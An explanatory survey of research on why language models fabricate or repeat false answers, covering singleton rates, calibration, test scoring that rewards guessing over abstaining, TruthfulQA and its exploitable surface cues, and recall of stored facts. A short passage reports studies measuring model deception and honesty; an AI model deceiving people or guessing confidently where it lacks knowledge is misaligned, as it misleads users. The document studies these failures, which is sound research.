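# How sparse or contested training data leads language models to false answers, and how wording can trigger them

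## What makes an answer untruthful, and how a model learns facts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it to predict, piece by piece, what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, and most of what it can later state about the world comes from those documents. The model usually gets a fact right when the documents mention it often and agree about it, but false answers become more likely when they rarely mention it or contradict each other. The wording of a question can make a false answer even more likely.

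These errors arise in different ways. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist and the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three popular chatbots also got the title of his doctoral dissertation wrong. Each gave a different, plausible title and named a different university, and they dated the degree to 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

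In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It answered that you may develop arthritis. Nothing in particular happens, but many people have written that knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

The birthday is a fabrication. The model lacked the true answer, or could not retrieve it, and made one up. The arthritis answer is what Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. Some errors are neither. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, instead of 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well. A model that fits its training text more closely should make fewer mistakes of this kind but, by Lin and colleagues' reasoning, produce more imitative falsehoods.

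### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of $n$ tokens the quantity to maximise is

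$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it.

This is also how a model learns facts. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a sentence naming Biden as the US president in 2024. Training on it raises the probability of "Biden" after the words that lead up to the name. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, who wrote it or when. If the corpus contains several answers to one question, training raises the probability of all of them. Ye and colleagues expect the model either to pick roughly at random among answers of similar probability or to settle on the most frequent one.

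False text can produce false answers, but Kalai and colleagues claim that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training document were true. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the text. The model has learned that a date follows the words "was born on", but it has no information about which date. Its best prediction is to spread the probability evenly over all 365 days, so an answer drawn from that prediction is wrong 364 times in 365. A model that always output "I don't know" would never err, but it would predict text very poorly, and pretraining trains models to predict text. Kalai and colleagues add that the problem has little to do with working word by word, since it affects any method that fits a probability distribution to a body of text. They tie its extent to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

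Post-training comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, on people's ratings of its output (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or on automatic scores. Post-training seems to work much better against imitative falsehoods than against fabrications. Kalai and colleagues cite several results in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is probably because a rater can look up whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and mark down an answer that gets it wrong.

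The usual way of scoring tests encourages models to fabricate answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a one per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up details.

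Post-training seems to change how a model answers but leave its internal distinction between true and false mostly as it was. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence for this from an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers found a direction in the pretrained model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, and used it to alter the activity of the post-trained versions. It flipped their true-or-false judgements about as well as a direction taken from the post-trained versions themselves.

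### Truth, lies and opinions

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. They judge claims by literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as untruthful even though it is correct astrology. "No comment" is truthful, and so is a true statement that doesn't answer the question. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering, so they also rate whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

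A liar asserts something they do not believe, so a sincere mistake is untruthful without being a lie. It is not obvious what "believe" means for a language model. Lin and colleagues point out that interpretability research at the time offered no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer. They avoid the question with a definition that depends only on the answer. Researchers who want to measure lying need a stand-in for belief, commonly the answer a model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a particular answer.

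Accuracy and honesty do not always improve together as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected published trends across model sizes. On MASK, a benchmark that scores honesty separately from accuracy, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports a slightly better result for open models on ordinary prompts. Their deception scores fell as size grew, though size accounted for only about a third of the variation (R² of 0.336 for deceptive behaviour and 0.360 for deceptive intention). Neither result tells us much about the arthritis answer, which can be explained without dishonesty because the claim was so common in GPT-3's training text.

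Opinions need their own category. Ye and colleagues mention the question of whether to donate blood, which has a wide range of answers on the web. One model might urge donation and another might call it a personal choice, without either saying anything false. A change of wording that moves a model from one of these answers to the other causes a stance shift. This shift may well matter, but it is untruthful only if the new answer also contains a false claim, such as one about the medical risks.

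### Sparse coverage, contested coverage and framing

Coverage of a subject is sparse when the training text mentions it few times, and contested when the text gives incompatible versions of it. Contested does not mean that the truth is in doubt. It describes the documents, and plenty of well-established facts have a large literature denying them. A subject can have either property without the other:

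| Subject | Sparse? | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birthday | No | No |
| Adam Kalai's birthday | Yes | No |
| Who was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 | No | Yes |
| A border skirmish (invented here) that four news reports mention, two giving one army's version and two the other's | Yes | Yes |

Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on widely documented facts like Einstein's birthday. But GPT-3 answered that the US government had caused the September 11 attacks, despite the huge volume of accurate text about them. More coverage does not help much if a good part of it is wrong.

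Documents disagree for various reasons, not all of which involve a falsehood. Some text is wrong, and some was right when it was written but is now out of date. Ye and colleagues observe that pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, while pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak. Documents may also disagree because scientists haven't settled a question yet, in which case the honest answer is that nobody knows. It probably also matters whether the false versions agree with one another, since that gives a model one consistent story to learn.

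Framing is a change in a question's wording that leaves the fact at issue the same. "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" and "Why does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" both concern the same medical fact, but the second is a loaded question because it assumes the false answer. Replacing "your knuckles" with "your eggs" is not framing, because it changes the fact at issue.

Lin and colleagues edited their questions in two ways. Paraphrasing them made little difference to how truthful the models were. Changing one to three words, so that a question about a misconception became one about ordinary trivia or common sense, made a large difference. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions, and the largest did well. The content of the original questions evidently caused most of the false answers. But the paraphrases were meant to restate the questions without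 slanting them, so the experiment doesn't show what effect slanted wording has.

### TruthfulQA and what became of its main finding

TruthfulQA, the benchmark behind these experiments, has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote all of them, aiming for questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. An outside researcher answered a sample of 250 questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. Of those answers, 94% were true, compared with 58% of the best model's answers.

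The result that drew attention was that larger models did worse. These are the figures for GPT-3 at four sizes, counted in parameters (another word for weights):

| GPT-3 size | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

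When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. As the last column shows, part of the small models' advantage came from uninformative answers like the first, and the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall with size. Uninformative answers also help explain the 58%, which came from the 175-billion-parameter model with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Under that prompt, only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

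Empty answers cannot fully explain the decline, though, because larger models also did worse when they had to choose among answers already written. Lin and colleagues had removed the questions that the biggest GPT-3 answered well, but this filtering is unlikely to explain the decline either. GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that played no part in the filtering, showed the same decline. GPT-3 broadly did too on the 380 unfiltered questions, with a small recovery at the largest size. In 2023, Michaelov and Bergen found the pattern within single training runs as well, in *Emergent Inabilities?*. The TruthfulQA scores of Pythia 12B, an open model, got worse as pretraining went on, and the drop was bigger for larger models.

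The decline with size has not lasted, and the first exceptions came within months. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with human feedback and gave them a web browser, and the larger versions gave a higher share of true and informative answers. In 2025, the benchmark's creators reported in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that the most capable models now tended to score highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human level. The decline had ended even for models with no post-training, although these still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. The creators took that gap as a sign that post-training substantially improves truthfulness. However, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 25% after post-training on human preferences, with most of the drop coming from the initial stage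 of training on example answers.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) examines public benchmark scores for 63 models without post-training, from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores first fall as the models get better at common-sense reasoning, then rise. Scores start rising at about 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another. They show no dip in Phi and Qwen3, two families whose developers heavily curated the training text. Amin acknowledges that the comparison between generations of Qwen cannot separate the effect of curation from other changes in training. But GPT-3 still did badly at 175 billion parameters, far beyond any of these turning points, so size alone can't explain the differences. The choice of training text plausibly explains much of the rest.

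It is less clear how much the high scores mean. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models performed very similarly on both versions, so the models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much. But the new version can also be gamed without the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words, and it picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature, as one might expect in a test about myths, where the right answer is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of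 476 questions on which this method barely beats chance.

Even if TruthfulQA is cleaned, a high score on it is weak evidence that a model will answer correctly about birthdays, dissertation titles and other facts that hardly anyone has written down. Each question comes with a source for the right answer, and for the knuckles question that source is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. Many of these myths are famous enough to have been debunked in print, and a model can learn from the debunking too.

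## Why facts seen only once lead to guessing

Some facts follow no pattern. A reader who has seen a million birthdays still can't work out a stranger's, because one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In the journal version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they contrast birthdays with spelling and grammar, whose rules recur in every document. A model can learn those rules from a sample of text and apply them to sentences it has never seen.

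A model therefore has to guess about birthdays more often when its training text leaves out more people. Nobody can count those people directly, but the text gives a good estimate of how often they would come up.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

Good–Turing estimation goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a corpus contains $N$ statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from a much larger stock. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn would be about someone the first $N$ don't mention. Its Good–Turing estimate is the share of the $N$ statements that are singletons, meaning that their subject appears exactly once.

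We can see why this works by removing one statement from the corpus and checking whether any others mention the same person. If the person was a singleton, none do. The share of singletons is therefore the share of statements about someone who appears nowhere else in the corpus, and the next statement should be about a new person about as often.

Algebra also shows that the expected share of singletons is close to the expected missing mass. Suppose one person accounts for a fraction $p$ of the whole stock. That person adds $p(1-p)^{N-1}$ to the expected share of singletons and $p(1-p)^{N}$ to the expected missing mass. The two amounts differ only by a factor of $1-p$, which is very close to 1 for anyone obscure, and summed over all people, the difference is at most $1/N$. By the formulas in the supplement to the journal version, an estimate from a single sample of a million statements is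 also close, within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time.

The estimate concerns people the corpus never mentions, not the singletons, whose birthdays a model could have learned from the corpus. A high share of singletons is a sign that questions about unmentioned people would be common.

### From missing facts to wrong answers

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues turned this estimate into a lower limit on the errors of a pretrained model. They imagine a world of questions in which each question $c$ has a fixed set of possible answers. Chance picks one of these as the right answer, independently of all the other questions. The training data consists of $N$ question-and-answer pairs. None of the answers is false, though some may be "I don't know". Then for any training method, with probability of at least 99%,

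$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta .$$

The terms are:

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model answers wrongly, if questions come up as often as they do in the source of the training data.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by $N$. An "I don't know" does not count as an answer.
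- $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. For birthdays it is always 364.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take every answer to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c |E_c|$. Then $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model puts on these answers and the frequency with which they really occur.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts are singletons, and conclude that a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out the corrections. The one for wrong answers is small, since 2/364 is about half a percentage point. The one for $N$ can be large, as these calculations from the formula show:

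| Birthday statements in the data ($N$) | Correction for $N$ | Lower limit on errors, if $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The formula implies nothing when the training data contains fewer than about 330,000 statements about birthdays, and "at least 20%" is a fair summary only once there are roughly a hundred million. The size of the whole corpus doesn't matter here.

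The proof relates a model's errors in writing answers to its errors in judging them. Any language model can be used as a judge that accepts an answer if the model's probability for it exceeds $1/\min_c |E_c|$ and rejects it otherwise. The judge is tested on a mixture in which half the answers are right and half are random wrong ones. If the answer to a question never appeared in the training data, the judge has no basis for telling right from wrong and errs half the time on average. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from correction terms, a model's rate of wrong answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. Since twice one half is one, the model errs on nearly all the unseen questions that it ought to answer, and the singleton rate estimates how common those questions are.

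The lower limit on the error rate can't be much higher than this. The supplement describes a calibrated method that memorises every answer in the data. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the source text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 20% singletons and a hundred million statements, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. All of its errors are on unseen questions, because it has memorised the answers to the singletons.

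### The part that calibration plays

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Pretraining pushes a language model toward this kind of calibration. If a model gave its favoured answers too much probability in total, scaling them all down would make the training text more probable under the model. Training adjusts the weights to make that text more probable, so it should remove most of this excess. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account.

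The link between calibration and false statements comes from an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). It considers a model that produces statements freely, with no question to answer and no option of abstaining. One of its examples is an invented post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write such posts all the time, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability. When the model generates text, it will produce similar posts, and most will describe lunches that never happened. If half of such posts occur only once in the training text, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it reports.

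Their lower limit has the same form as the later one. It is the share of singletons, which they call "monofacts", minus miscalibration and some small corrections. Its two main assumptions are that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that making a model badly calibrated is not enough to avoid false statements. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same two assumptions, a model with any innovation will, with high probability, also produce false statements, so the safe course in this setting is to repeat what was in the data.

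In these two papers, a "fact" is anything in the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The theory therefore applies to sparse text but not to contested text.

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge other limits. They study only one of many statistical causes of false statements. Their kind of calibration concerns what statements mean rather than how they are worded, and it is infeasible to compute for many models. Facts in real text also overlap. For example, anyone who ate a sandwich at Salumeria has also been there. They also say that models might err less than the theory requires because real documents each contain many facts.

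### Why models guess when they could abstain

Fabrication is still avoidable. A system that combined a lookup table of known answers with a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable on the grounds that models can abstain.

A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as people do in its pretraining text. Those people were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which may not match the model's gaps. Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the text therefore would not produce a model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Post-training would have to teach a model to do that.

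Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Access to a search engine does not change this incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing. Scoring rules that penalise wrong guesses would change it.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy score is slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained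 if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

I would expect developers to feel this pressure, since they use test scores to choose training data and methods.

However, the argument shows what the scores reward without showing how closely developers follow them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, which suggests that developers don't have to follow the scores closely.

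### Simulations with a known number of singletons

Nobody knows the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus for every kind of fact, so testing the theory requires artificial data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each statement, built from data in the film database IMDb, listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. To vary the share of singletons, Miao and Kearns repeated each fact a random number of times, using distributions in which a few facts occur very often. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

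The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when there were no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. That is half the slope one might naively expect, but it is consistent with the theory, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singletons. The singleton share alone is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data. Some of the errors probably also occur because the bigram model picks a year based only on the genre, so it can easily attach one film's year to another.

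Miao and Kearns then held the singleton share fixed and deliberately made the models overconfident by counting a random subset of the training statements one extra time. Repeating 312 of 5,000 statements, about 6%, halved the share of false statements in some cases. The effect was strongest where singletons were common. Repeating the whole corpus had no effect because the proportions stayed the same. They think repetition shifts probability toward statements the model has learned well, so it less often produces the uncertain combinations where most errors lie.

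Results on neural networks were more mixed. Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 artificial biographies and used them to train four small models further. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the data ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% reduction is weak evidence of what repetition would do in chatbots. A model trained this way may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

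### Singletons and scientific discovery

Deleting singletons from the training text to reduce false statements would backfire for birthdays. The singleton rate would fall to zero, but the model would know fewer birthdays, and people could still ask about the deleted ones. The theorem would also no longer apply, because the remaining text would not be a random sample.

Discoveries, like fabrications, are statements absent from the training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave practically no room for discoveries. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and nearly all of them are false, a model can find the true ones only by luck. In chemistry, however, existing knowledge makes some untested materials more plausible than others.

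Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore replace the assumption with a "frontier" of candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one false statement for each discovery.

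Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, were trained on sets of equal size whose singleton rates ranged from 0% to 100%. In one task, the model had to propose the formula of a material with given properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the other task, the model had to find the single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded one. Both models made steadily more discoveries in both tasks as the singleton rate rose.

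Discoveries still rose when Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of different chemical systems fixed and changed only how many of them appeared once, so the variety of the training data can't explain the relationship. The relationship disappeared, however, when they trained on the same data three or five times. In a test of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same 2024 copy as the training data, falsehoods rose along with discoveries.

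However, "singleton" has a looser meaning in this study. In the materials task, it is a set of chemical elements that occurs in just one training example, which is more like a thinly covered area than an isolated fact. The results are a good reason to keep rare material in scientific training data, but they have little bearing on birthdays, where a model can only guess an answer it hasn't seen because other birthdays don't help predict it.

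### Errors the theory does not explain

The theory does not cover facts that follow from rules. A model may never have seen the inequality 17 < 252,395, but it can learn how numbers work, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong. Many other facts are partly predictable. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the pattern and correctly say what they ate, and where, on a day nobody wrote about.

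The titles of books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. They are arbitrary, and false references were among the best-known fabrications of early chatbots. But authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Singletons should therefore be rare among titles, in which case the theory gives no reason for a model to invent them. The same may well be true of the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which three chatbots got wrong, because a dissertation probably appears in more than one catalogue.

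Models may guess partly because one or two mentions of a fact are often too few for them to learn it. The theorem allows for a perfect learner that remembers everything it reads once, and real models fall well short of that. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining text, and found that recall was unreliable for facts with few documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes a likely mechanism. The number of training adjustments that reinforce a fact is, on average, proportional to how often the fact occurs. A rare fact gets few adjustments, and later training on more common material can overwrite them.

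Kalai and Vempala suggest another cause, that models lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. That may have been true of older models, but it is less convincing for today's leading models, which store most of the facts in Wikipedia and still fail to produce some of them when asked.

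## Rare facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

It's impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but failed to produce it. Researchers have often assumed the fact was missing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audits 91 papers on hallucination. About 15% of them conclude that models need outside knowledge, but most of those papers never tested whether the error would go away with a different phrasing, instruction or method of sampling the answer.

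In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has a fact stored in its weights, which they call encoding, and whether it can produce the fact when asked, which they call recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in pretraining, and used a language model with web search to write ten questions about each. They asked 13 models these questions and collected more than four million answers.

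### How the two tests work

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model encodes this fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the start of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and asked it to complete the sentence. In a second version, they ended the same passage with a direct question about the bassist. They ran each version eight times and counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct.

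The recall test left out the passage. Two differently worded questions asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions asked for the band that Paterson had formed. The fact counts as known only if the model answers all four correctly more than half the time. The remaining four questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered the recall questions with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the answer. The encoding tests never allowed thinking, because a model might use it to work out a fact it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues then sorted the facts into five profiles. Here are the shares for two leading models and for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google:

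| Profile | Encoded? | Recalled? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

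GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall about 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Greater size seems to help storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the tests work. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four. The encoding tests also never ask the reverse question, which asks for the band, so a model that can always name the bassist but never the band counts as having a recall failure. When the larger models answered without thinking, 40–50% of their failures were on the reverse questions only. But some of the gap remains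 on the direct questions, where GPT-5 missed about 17% of its encoded facts, compared with 26% on the reverse ones.

Calderon and colleagues think models store the link in both directions, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options could work forwards from the band to its bassist, even if it had stored nothing that leads from Paterson to the band.

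### Rare and popular facts

As a measure of rarity, Calderon and colleagues used the number of visits to the Wikipedia page a fact came from. They compared the least-visited fifth with the most-visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro the results were:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled without thinking, out of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
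| Recalled with thinking, out of those encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that Gemini 3 Pro can recall about 60% of all the rare facts without thinking. Of the remaining 40%, only about 5 or 6 percentage points are facts it has not encoded. The other leading models show the same pattern. Earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues, usually attributed errors on rare facts to the model having too little capacity or too little text to learn them. That may well have been right for the models they studied, since small models in the new tests still fail to encode many rare facts.

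Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall depends on the conditions in which the model learned the fact. A popular fact probably appears in many contexts, so a new question is likely to resemble one of them. A rare fact may have appeared only in passages much like its Wikipedia article, and a bare question lacks most of that context. Wording seems to matter less than context, since neutral rephrasing made no significant difference on average.

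### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. This is surprising because questions like who played bass in a band don't require step-by-step reasoning.

With thinking, the models that developers had trained to think gave the right answer in a higher share of attempts. This suggests that thinking does more than vary a model's answers and so raise the chance that one is right by luck. Calderon and colleagues consider it less likely that these models deduced the answers from other facts, because thinking let them correctly answer questions about 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. They acknowledge that this difference doesn't rule out deduction. A model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed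 to deduce it.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. The experiments replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a cleaned version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model evidently benefits from extra computation even when the text contains no useful content. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never did as well as real reasoning.

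The content of the reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. This short list produced most of the improvement, measured by the chance that at least one of several answers is right. They call this effect factual priming. For example, a model asked where Oasis played their first show might first recall that the band came from Manchester, which could make it easier to retrieve the name of the Boardwalk, a club there.

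Priming can also lead to errors, because the model supplies the facts itself and may invent them. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the intermediate facts and found that reasoning with invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

How much thinking helps probably depends on training. When Calderon and colleagues merely told Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models more often got at least one of eight answers right but less often got nearly all of them right. Even models trained to think may not yet do it well when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions. The same prompt didn't help on mathematics problems, perhaps because training had already taught the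 models to reason well about those.

### Commoner facts that take the place of rare ones

A model that can't recall a fact usually gives some other answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that this answer often comes from a more common fact that shares words with the rare one. In their example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The name fits "famous" and "North Korea", but the model answered as if "singer" were not there.

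Their definition starts with two groups of training statements that share some words, $X$. The common group has $m$ statements, each with distinguishing words $x_a$ and the answer $Y_a$. The rare group has $n$ statements, with distinguishing words $x_b$ and the answer $Y_b$. Overshadowing happens when a prompt contains $X$ and $x_b$ but the model answers $Y_a$. They measure it by the ratio

$$R = \frac{P(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{P(Y_a \mid X, x_a)},$$

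which compares how often the model gives the common answer where it is wrong with how often it gives it where it is right. If $R$ is 1, the distinguishing words have no effect at all.

Zhang and colleagues found that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

- $P = m/n$ is the relative popularity of the common group.
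- $L$ is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In the North Korea prompt, "singer" is one token and the shared words are six, so $L$ is 7.
- $S$ is the size of the model.

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of common statements per rare one from 2 to 10 adds as much to $R$ as increasing it from 10 to 50.

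To set these ratios exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. None of the statements contradicted another, so conflicting or false text can't have caused the errors. They then used the fitted lines to predict how often existing models would make such errors after further training on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%.

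Question length also affected a finished model's answers. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, the usual answer for the thought experiment with a living cat.

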